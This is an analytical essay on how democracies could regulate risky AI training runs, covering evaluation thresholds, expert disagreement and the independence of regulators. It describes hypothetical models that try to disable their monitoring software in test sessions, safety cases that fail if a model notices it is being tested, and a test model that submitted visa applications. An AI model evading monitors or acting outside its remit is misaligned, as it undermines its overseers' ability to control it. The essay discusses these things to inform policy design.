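Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have challenged the idea that estimating p is a purely factual job for experts, even if elected politicians set the threshold. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because scientists can never verify a hypothesis completely, they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

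An obvious objection is that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and let someone else decide whether it is low enough. Rudner replied that stating a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires deciding when the evidence is sufficient. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a cautious panel can give a range and describe its doubts. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* grants that critics were right to fault his argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. An AI panel would be in that position. If the law requires it to pass or fail a model, it has to turn a range of estimates into a single verdict, and it will lean towards whichever mistake it fears less.

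Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds such choices much earlier in the research. "Inductive risk", a term she takes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers have to decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as a real effect. In any given experiment, a stricter standard leads them to blame fewer harmless chemicals but miss more harmful ones.

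A hypothetical test shows how much this could matter for AI. Suppose a tolerable model tries to disable its monitoring software in 1% of test sessions, a dangerous model does so in 5%, and evaluators run 100 sessions.

| Rule for failing a model | Tolerable models that fail | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 attempt in 100 sessions | 63% | 0.6% |
| At least 4 attempts in 100 sessions | 2% | 26% |
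| At least 13 attempts in 500 sessions | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Statistics can provide the percentages, but it can't determine which of the first two rules to choose. An evaluator who worries about holding back useful medicine might choose four attempts, while one who worries about escape might choose one. The longer test is better than either, as Douglas notes of larger experiments generally, but it takes five times as many sessions. Somebody has to decide whether the extra certainty is worth making the company wait.

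Evaluators make similar choices about data and interpretation, such as whether to count a session in which the monitor crashed as an attempt to disable it, and whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour outside it. Some philosophers would leave the users of the results to weigh the consequences of error. Douglas answers that the users never see most of these choices, so they cannot correct for them. For example, a minister who receives a pass certificate does not know how many crashed sessions the evaluators left out.

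She also limits the role of values. The horror of a catastrophe is a good reason to demand more evidence of safety, but it is not evidence that a model is dangerous, and the hope of a cure is not evidence that it is safe. A panel can therefore make value judgements without inventing its findings. Politicians could make the most important of these judgements themselves by setting legal limits on error, such as requiring that a test let through no more than 1 in 100 dangerous models. They could not anticipate every crashed session, so the panel would have to publish how it handled those sessions.

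### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Ord and his co-authors put their warning about the collider's safety calculations into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, A the case in which the safety argument is sound, and ¬A the case in which it is not:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

A safety certificate gives only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a verifier certifies a risk of 1 in a million, but the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it does. The overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the law allowed a risk of up to 1 in 100,000, the training run would be approved on the basis of the certificate even though its overall risk exceeded the limit.

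A 1% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being bad enough to retract. An American nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left a lithium reaction out of their model. The safety case for an American collider that opened in 2000 used the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions as evidence of safety, without accounting for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider ran for five years before two researchers found this gap, although their corrected estimate of the risk was still minute.

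Very small probabilities should reassure a regulator much less than they seem to. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that figure is dozens of orders of magnitude higher.

When the certified risk is 1 in a million, doubt about the argument behind it should raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. In the middle of the scale, doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it, and a flaw would make little difference to an estimate of 10%. One objection is that this method would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out every flaw. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and not dropping it is just as likely to do so. *Big Bang,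 Low Bar* (2023) considers the same worry about AI. It accepts that a larger possible disaster makes smaller probabilities matter, but points out that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

A second, independent safety argument greatly reduces the risk. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls from about 100 in a million to about 2 in a million. Independence is difficult to achieve, though. Two arguments that both rely on the model not noticing when it is under test would fail together. Ord and colleagues also recommend splitting the assessors into two teams, one trying to estimate the risk objectively and the other trying to demonstrate danger, with each criticising the other's work. A regulator would need a similar arrangement to estimate P(¬A), because a verifier has little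 reason to publish a high estimate of its own chance of error.

### How far apart the experts are

Everyone in the legislators' example accepted an estimate of 0.5%, but real estimates differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero.

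Surveys and forecasts narrow the range somewhat. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares answers from attendees of an event at Harvard with AI researchers' answers to a similar question in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts to assume that AI advances rapidly by 2030. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus as of March 2026.

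All these figures concern AI as a whole, but a regulator has to judge one training run. The last column of the table crudely converts them to a risk per run by assuming that 20 future runs will share the risk equally.

| Who | Catastrophe in question | Estimate | Risk per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, mean (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's part | About 3% | 0.15% |
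| AI researchers in 2023, median (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% | 0.26% |
| Experts, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, given rapid progress | 10% | 0.53% |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean | As for the median | 16.2% | 0.88% |
| Harvard audience, mean | Nearly the same as for the researchers | 50.5% | 3.5% |

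Every group except the Harvard audience would allow an average run at a threshold of 1%, but no group would at 0.1%. For most of these groups, the choice between 99B and 999B matters more than whose estimate the regulator believes. But the conversion probably understates the risk of the later runs, which will produce the most capable systems. If a single run carried half of the 10% in the third row, it would fail at either threshold.

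The rows are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that such estimates conflict because many experts give no time frame, mean different things by "doom", and make different assumptions about how AI and institutions will develop. Amodei's 10 to 25%, for example, covers something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025), which could include disasters that Metaculus would not count. The Harvard audience chose to attend, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. The researchers' mean is three times their median, so even one set of answers can support two conclusions. The mean gives more weight to a worried minority, so choosing between the mean and the median is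 another judgement about which mistake is worse.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts helps to explain the disagreement. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. When asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6 and industry professionals 3.6.

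The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Ignorance may explain part of the optimism, but worry may equally have led people to read about safety. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, so the percentages are rough.

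Whoever appoints a panel could therefore largely determine its estimate by choosing how many members come from each camp. The panel could still certify narrower claims, such as whether a model got past its safeguards in 500 attempts, whether the company followed its own plan, or whether the evidence supports the company's stated risk. It could also publish the spread of its members' estimates, but it could not honestly certify a single probability of catastrophe.

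If estimates of a training run's risk range from 0.05% to 5% and the limit is 1%, whether the run proceeds depends on who has the burden of proof. The run waits if the company must show that it is safe, and goes ahead if the regulator must show that it is dangerous. Experts have no technical basis for choosing between these rules.

### Citizens choose the ends, experts the means

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, has proposed a division of labour that seems to suit this problem. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, he argues that citizens are in the "driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims and the trade-offs between them. Experts and officials work out how to achieve those aims and what the consequences will be. He reasons that people come to understand their own values and interests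 in everyday life, but few have time to master the details of policy.

Under this division, citizens should set the threshold, since it is a trade-off between safety and the benefits of AI. Dahl reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, adds that the aims must be reasonably determinate. An aim such as "prevent catastrophe while encouraging innovation" would therefore leave the real choice to the experts, whereas a limit of 0.1% would not.

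Experts who choose a test also choose which errors to risk. This problem, known as inductive risk, makes the division between technical and political decisions less clear. Christiano's scheme can allow for it if elected representatives set the limits on error and the burden of proof as well as the threshold. Experts would still make many smaller value judgements, but within limits that voters could change.

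Expert disagreement is a more serious problem. Christiano treats expertise as a filter that removes theories with little support among specialists. Politicians may act on any theory that remains, even without a good reason to prefer it to the others, and he accepts that this can make policy quite arbitrary. His main examples are minimum wages and trade, where a government can reverse a bad policy. For AI, both of Field's clusters would pass the filter, so a government that wanted a run to proceed could adopt the view of AI as a controllable tool and meet Christiano's standard.

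A stricter rule would allow a run only if its risk were below the threshold on every surviving view. That would give the most worried respectable group a veto over almost every run, and companies would soon be disputing which groups count as respectable. A legislature could instead require, say, three quarters of a mixed panel to put the risk below the threshold. Choosing that fraction would mean trading off the risk of disaster against delay, so elected representatives should make that choice too.

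Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts to actually pursue citizens' aims. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that experts are doing so. He replied that citizens can have this confidence without becoming experts, because rival parties and specialists have reasons to object publicly when a policy relies on bad science. This works only when the rivals can see the evidence, and AI companies control most of it. Citizens could better judge what outside experts' silence means if every panel published its dissenting estimates and a list of what the company had not let it examine.

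## Can a technical body be kept free of political pressure?

Experts are more likely to publish an unwelcome estimate of risk if nobody can dismiss them for it. Legislatures have usually tried to give them that protection, and the hope for AI is that a protected official would refuse a dangerous training run even if a president wanted it. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the strongest form of this protection at one federal agency, for reasons that apply to most of the others. Congress would probably have to create an AI regulator without it.

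### How Congress protected its regulators

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was the model for much of the effort to insulate American agencies from political pressure. The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), describes five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms to staggered seven-year terms. No party may hold more than three seats. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for cause, which the statute defined as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

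On average, a seat opened about every 17 months, so a president could normally fill only about three of the five in a four-year term. The party limit kept at least two commissioners from outside the majority party, who could read the same files and publish dissents. Both features depended on the rule about dismissal, because a president who can fire commissioners at will can remove them before their seven-year terms end.

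The Supreme Court accepted this design in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner whose politics he disliked. The justices reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power, because it mainly helped Congress with reports and the courts with cases. Congress later created many agencies on the same pattern, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.

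### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to three. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), issued on 29 June, overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the limit on dismissing FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers.

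Chief Justice John Roberts began from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out the laws alone, and Roberts argued that the officers who help answer to the president only if the president can dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which he classed as executive work. An AI agency that ordered a company to stop training would be doing executive work too.

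Roberts defended the ruling as a gain in accountability. He quoted James Madison's description of a chain in which the lowest officials depend on the president "and the President on the community". This resembles the chain of delegation that Bovens describes. When a protected commission fails, voters cannot remove its members, and the president can disown them. After *Slaughter*, a president whose AI regulator approved a disastrous run could not blame a predecessor's appointees.

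He also doubted that insulation produces neutral experts, and wrote that it does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance". Officials beyond the president's reach still need money and new laws from Congress, so they tend to follow its members instead. He quoted a 2001 article on this point by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and dissented in the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, finding the old idea of agencies run by neutral technical experts a bit "quaint". Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, an account by supporters of the ruling, quotes his opinion.

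Blaming the president, like any accountability after the fact, helps little if the mistake is irreversible. Even for lesser mistakes, the threat of blame is weaker in a second term, when the president cannot run again.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution contains no clause on dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She thought the founders' views were too mixed to justify overturning a practice that dates back to the first modern independent agency, in 1887. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) similarly criticizes Roberts for choosing historical evidence to fit his conclusion. Sotomayor also objected that the majority had left its exceptions undefined, and predicted that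 "chaos will follow", as quoted by the ABA Journal.

Congress gave these agencies wide powers on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court removed that independence but left the powers in place. Gorsuch acknowledged that Congress might now need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back, since presidents rarely give up power. For AI, the most troubling consequence is that if Congress let an agency stop training runs, it would be giving that power to the current president and future presidents.

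### Why Lisa Cook kept her seat

On the same day, the Court ruled that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the law lets a president remove them only for cause. By five votes to four, the Court held that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to answer the charge. It did not decide whether the allegation, if true, would be sufficient cause.

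Trump's lawyers had not disputed that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve, but the majority settled the point anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history. The first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders, and a second bank had similar independence. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. He added that the country had suffered "ruinous financial panics" after it gave up an independent bank, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

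Supporters of an independent AI regulator could argue that it resembles a central bank. Both have to keep a promise that politicians will be tempted to break, which is the problem of credible commitment that Majone described, and both can damage the whole country if they fail. But the majority in *Cook* relied mainly on the Federal Reserve's historical lineage, and the Congressional Research Service expects that other agencies would need a precedent from the founding era. AI regulation has no good one. The nearest may be the board that Congress set up in 1790 to examine inventions for patents, but the president could dismiss all three of its members, the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General.

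Congress could try giving the job of licensing AI to the Federal Reserve. According to Jones Day (2026), a law firm, the law is unsettled on how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors are protected from removal. Licensing AI has nothing to do with managing the currency, so the attempt would probably fail, and it might put the governors' existing protection at risk. The ruling does not bind other countries, so European governments can still give an AI regulator secure tenure, although such a body could do little to stop a training run in California.

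### What independence has done for central banks

Most of the evidence that insulation from politics works comes from monetary policy. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent, averaged about 8%. Independence showed no clear relation to economic growth or unemployment, so countries seemed to get lower inflation without much harm to growth or employment.

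The economist Adam Posen argued in 1995 that strong opposition to inflation among banks and other lenders might explain both central bank independence and low inflation. These lenders, he argued, press politicians to create an independent central bank and also help it keep prices stable. A study of up to 72 countries by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that in developing countries, a central bank's legal independence did not predict low inflation. How often its governor lost the job was a better predictor.

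These findings suggest that an AI regulator would face a similar temptation to give way to political pressure. To resist, it would need allies who wanted it to refuse, as central banks have lenders who want stable prices. It is unclear who those allies would be, though insurers are one possibility. The public would also find it harder to tell when an AI regulator was failing, because there would be no equivalent of monthly inflation figures.

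Legal protection from dismissal does not prevent political pressure. Before the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, to make borrowing cheaper. White House tapes captured some of these conversations, and Nixon's aides gave the press a false story that Burns wanted a large pay rise. Nixon could not lawfully have fired Burns over interest rates, but the Federal Reserve still loosened policy, and inflation later rose sharply.

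In a 2024 working paper, Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, tried to measure political pressure on the Federal Reserve. He used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, then used the Nixon episode to separate pressure from ordinary business. He estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by more than 8% and does not increase output. The size of that estimate depends heavily on how well the Nixon episode represents other cases. Pressure would also be hard to tell from ordinary business at an AI regulator, because its head would have constant reasons to speak to the White House about security. A law could require the agency to publish a log of those contacts without disclosing their contents.

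### The nuclear regulator in 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer parallel than the Federal Reserve, because it decides case by case whether a hazardous project may proceed. Its five members serve staggered terms, and the law protects them from dismissal in the same words it uses for the FTC's commissioners.

On 23 May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. The order also required it to limit the fees it collects from applicants, so that slow reviews would cost it money, and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Three weeks later he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman whose term ran to 2029. Hanson said Trump gave no cause.

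Within a month, a president changed both the pace of a nuclear safety regulator's work and its membership, while *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. Designers of an AI regulator should expect the same, and the pressure could be greater because a company might want a training run approved within a week, whereas a nuclear plant takes years to build.

Serious accidents are too rare for a year or two of data to show whether these events have made reactors less safe, and some of the old delay was probably waste. The president was not alone in wanting speed, since large majorities of both parties in Congress had passed a law in 2024 telling the commission to license reactors more efficiently. An elected government is entitled to decide that a regulator is too slow, but it is dangerous to combine a deadline that leaves staff no time to finish their tests with a dismissal that discourages them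 from saying so.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, does not claim to be independent. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members. The group will send its findings to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

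According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started the 120-day clock, so by 12 February 2027 the force must give Trump a report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The president's science advisers are to write a separate study, partly on "model control and accountability".

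The group's powers are unclear, and the White House has published little about them. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, under its charter the group is to review how companies tell the government about hacks and other incidents. It can recommend improvements that existing law allows. Officials said industry would remain the main manager of the risks. Trump could extend the group's work beyond 120 days or move it to an agency.

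In October its leaders used stronger language, warning AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system through which companies would report breaches and other problems, and the charter raises the question of whether reporting should become a legal duty. But the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and no published account describes the group as having power to fine a company or halt a run. The group could recommend that the president use other powers, such as the export controls that made Anthropic switch off two models in June. Companies would then have to guess what the White House would tolerate, which gives them good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

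Clayton has also taken a position on the central trade-off. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and said that being first would make other risks easier to handle. This view is defensible, and an elected president may choose an adviser who holds it. But if Clayton's task force found the next training run safe enough, that finding would carry little weight as neutral science.

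The arrangement does rather well by the standard in *Slaughter*, since voters know that Trump is responsible for it. It is much weaker as a lasting institution. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and any later president could abolish it.

The Justice Department announced a parallel task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that this group can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. The task force is also the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. Coordination can stop two offices from duplicating a case, but it could also let a president's friendship or quarrel with a company affect a prosecution, although no one has reported that happening.

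### Safe from politicians, close to industry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Economists call this capture. Companies care intensely about a rule that costs them billions, while each member of the public has little reason to follow it. Capture can happen without bribery because officials who rely on an industry for information and future jobs may come to see things as the industry does.

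Insulation from politics does not protect a technical body from deferring to the companies it oversees. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve was as insulated as any American regulator, and its examiners worked inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little about the risks. His report described examiners who deferred to the banks and staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors. Evaluators embedded in AI companies have less authority than those examiners had and would face the same social pressure.

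The governor of California cannot dismiss members of the state's utilities regulator, yet emails released in 2014 showed executives of the gas and electricity company PG&E privately lobbying the regulator over which judge would hear one of their cases. A PG&E gas pipeline had exploded in 2010, killing eight people.

Putting a regulator under political control does not prevent capture either. The Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of a cabinet department, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed both Boeing's concealment and the agency's weak oversight. That record matters for Amodei's proposal to regulate AI the way aviation is regulated.

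The Super Intelligence Force is open to pressure from both sides. Before he entered government, Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that he helped to build the firm from its start in 2009. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, is an outside participant. They understand the business, and previous employment does not prove bias, but their experience is in funding technology companies, and the charter leaves most of the risk management to the industry. Trump says that the group will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, which may balance this if their views reach the report.

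An AI regulator would be unusually easy for companies to capture, because it would depend on a few of them for its evidence and compete with them for staff. Protecting officials from political pressure can make this worse. A long term protects an official from the president but gives companies more time to cultivate them. A short term puts the official back on the job market sooner. Good pay, a ban on working for a regulated company for several years after leaving, and public money for outside critics would help without weakening elected politicians' control over officials.

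### What can replace protection from dismissal

Congress can still protect the information and the procedure, even where it cannot protect the official.

| Arrangement | Who can remove its members | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Federal commission | The president, at any time | Whatever Congress grants, including power to stop it |
| Inspector working for Congress | Congress | Can investigate and publish |
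| State commission on the Californian model | Two-thirds of each house of the legislature, for cause | Could stop a run in that state, unless federal law overrides it |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer can replace it, and Commerce can revoke its licence | Can report and warn |

*Slaughter* leaves Congress free to create independent bodies that help it with its own work, such as investigating and reporting. The head of the Government Accountability Office already has this independence, serving a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. An AI inspector on the same terms could question companies and tell Congress what the president's appointees chose to ignore.

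An inspector who answers to Congress could not stop a training run. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, decided on spending cuts that the president then had to make. Because Congress could remove him, he could not execute the law. A statute that halted training automatically after an adverse report from Congress's inspector would have the same flaw. A U.S. federal AI body therefore probably cannot have both secure tenure and binding power over companies.

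Publishing an agency's findings protects them better than it protects the officials who produce them. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after it released poor employment figures. Because the bureau publishes on a schedule set in advance, the figures were already public, and everyone could see what had provoked him. An AI law could likewise require evaluators to publish their findings, except details that would help attackers, before the responsible official decides. This would not stop a president from appointing a more compliant evaluator next time.

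Private verifiers are not federal officers, so the president cannot fire them. But under the FRONTIER bill, the developer would choose its own verifier, and the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire, would license that verifier.

A state can do more to protect a commission from political pressure, because *Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution's rules about the president. California could give an AI commission the same tenure as its utilities regulators and the power to stop training in the state. Companies could still move their training elsewhere, as they could after a ballot measure, and the commission would face political pressure from the state instead of from Washington.

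The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also use voting rules to limit the president's control of a commission. Suppose a five-member AI commission has at most three members from one party and needs four votes to approve a large training run. A president who wants a run approved needs at least one vote from outside the president's party. Firing the two other members would leave three, too few to approve anything. A four-vote requirement would not restrain this president if runs could go ahead unless the commission voted to stop them, because the same firings would leave too few members to stop one.

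The president could nominate more agreeable people to the empty seats, but the Senate would have to confirm them. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general power to set procedures for agencies, though it has not ruled on a scheme designed to frustrate a president in this way. The drawback is that seats could stay empty for months, delaying harmless training runs as well as dangerous ones, because a Republican president will face a Democratic Senate from January.

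## Can democratic procedures act in time?

If the law requires approval before a training run, a commission that lacks the votes to approve the run can hold it up. Without such a requirement, training goes ahead until a legislature has the votes to forbid it, so slow elected bodies are a problem mainly for people who want to stop a run. AI may change so quickly that a law passes only after the run it should have prevented.

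### The Treebeard argument

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise, tree-like creature, to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. Treebeard needs a whole day just to say hello to another tree, and Amodei thinks governments have much the same problem with AI. He grants that they are often slow for good reasons, since they have grave powers and should not use them hastily. But he argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

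He gave the same reason for not yet giving representative governments a say in the constitution of Anthropic's models, the document of principles that his company uses to guide their behaviour. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this could happen one day, but not yet "because the legislative process is so slow". He could also imagine a law requiring every company's constitution to open with the same overriding section, but he thought that too rigid.

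The slowness of democratic procedures is a weak reason to bypass them in that case. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in 2023 and a new one in January 2026, and Congress has passed major laws in less time than that. Slowness is a much stronger reason when a model is misbehaving today.

Amodei acknowledged in the same interview that fast decisions have their own dangers. He worries that someone will hand him a half-page memo and give him two minutes to choose between A and B, that he will say, "I have to eat lunch. Let's do B," and that this might turn out to be the most consequential choice of all.

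Tolkien's story also ends better for slow institutions than the comparison suggests. Treebeard's people deliberate for three days, then march on the enemy's fortress and wreck it within about a day. Amodei's essay ends similarly, claiming that the forest is waking up and that a broad coalition could pass sensible policies much faster than usual.

### Five procedures and a four-month doubling

The table compares how long democratic procedures take with how fast AI improves. METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated in mid-2026 that this length doubles about every four months. The table divides the duration of one documented example of each procedure by four months to estimate how many doublings would occur in that time.

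| Procedure | Example | Duration | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order | Washington state's suit against President Trump's travel ban, 2017 | 4 days from filing | 0.03 | 2% |
| Emergency statute | US bank rescue, 2008 | 13 days from the Treasury's proposal | 0.1 | 8% |
| National citizens' assembly | French climate convention, 2019–20 | About 9 months from first session to report | 2¼ | About 5 times |
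| Ordinary statute | EU AI Act, 2021–24 | 39 months from proposal to entry into force | About 10 | About 900 times |
| US federal rule | Average of 16 rules that the Government Accountability Office studied in 2009 | About 4 years | 12 | About 4,000 times |

The 16 federal rules took from about one year to nearly 14. The French process took longer than the assembly's nine months, because its members could only make recommendations and parliament did not pass the resulting climate law until July 2021.

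The last column is mostly extrapolation, although it looks precise. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level by spring. Multiplying 16 hours by 4,000 gives a task that would take one person more than 30 years, and nobody has a test for that. The result depends heavily on the assumed pace. Over four years, task length would grow more than 100-fold at the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025, and more than 80,000-fold at the 89-day doubling time it found for the period since 2024.

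The table shows reasonably well how out of date a law can become while people are writing it. If drafters chose their safety tests for the models of 2021, they would probably learn little from those tests about the models of 2024. Task length does not measure danger, though, because a model that can work alone for a month may be better contained than a weaker one.

A law is less likely to become outdated if it regulates something that changes slowly. A rule that no model may train on a computer with an unmonitored internet connection would be as useful after ten doublings as after one. Even if a power takes years to create, using it may take only hours.

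A regulator that starts late may have a harder job as well as less time. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

Companies or governments could slow the pace of AI, though. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, a nine-month assembly would last about one doubling instead of two. This arithmetic underlies Amodei's claim that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. If AI instead speeds up the building of its own successors, as Amodei warned in September, the same assembly would span more doublings.

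### What Congress managed in 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so his office had a draft before the public knew about the breach. Four months later, after one doubling, the bill was still in committee, although it was short and had sponsors from both parties.

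In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone a recess until the House passed AI safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported. By December Congress had still not agreed on any.

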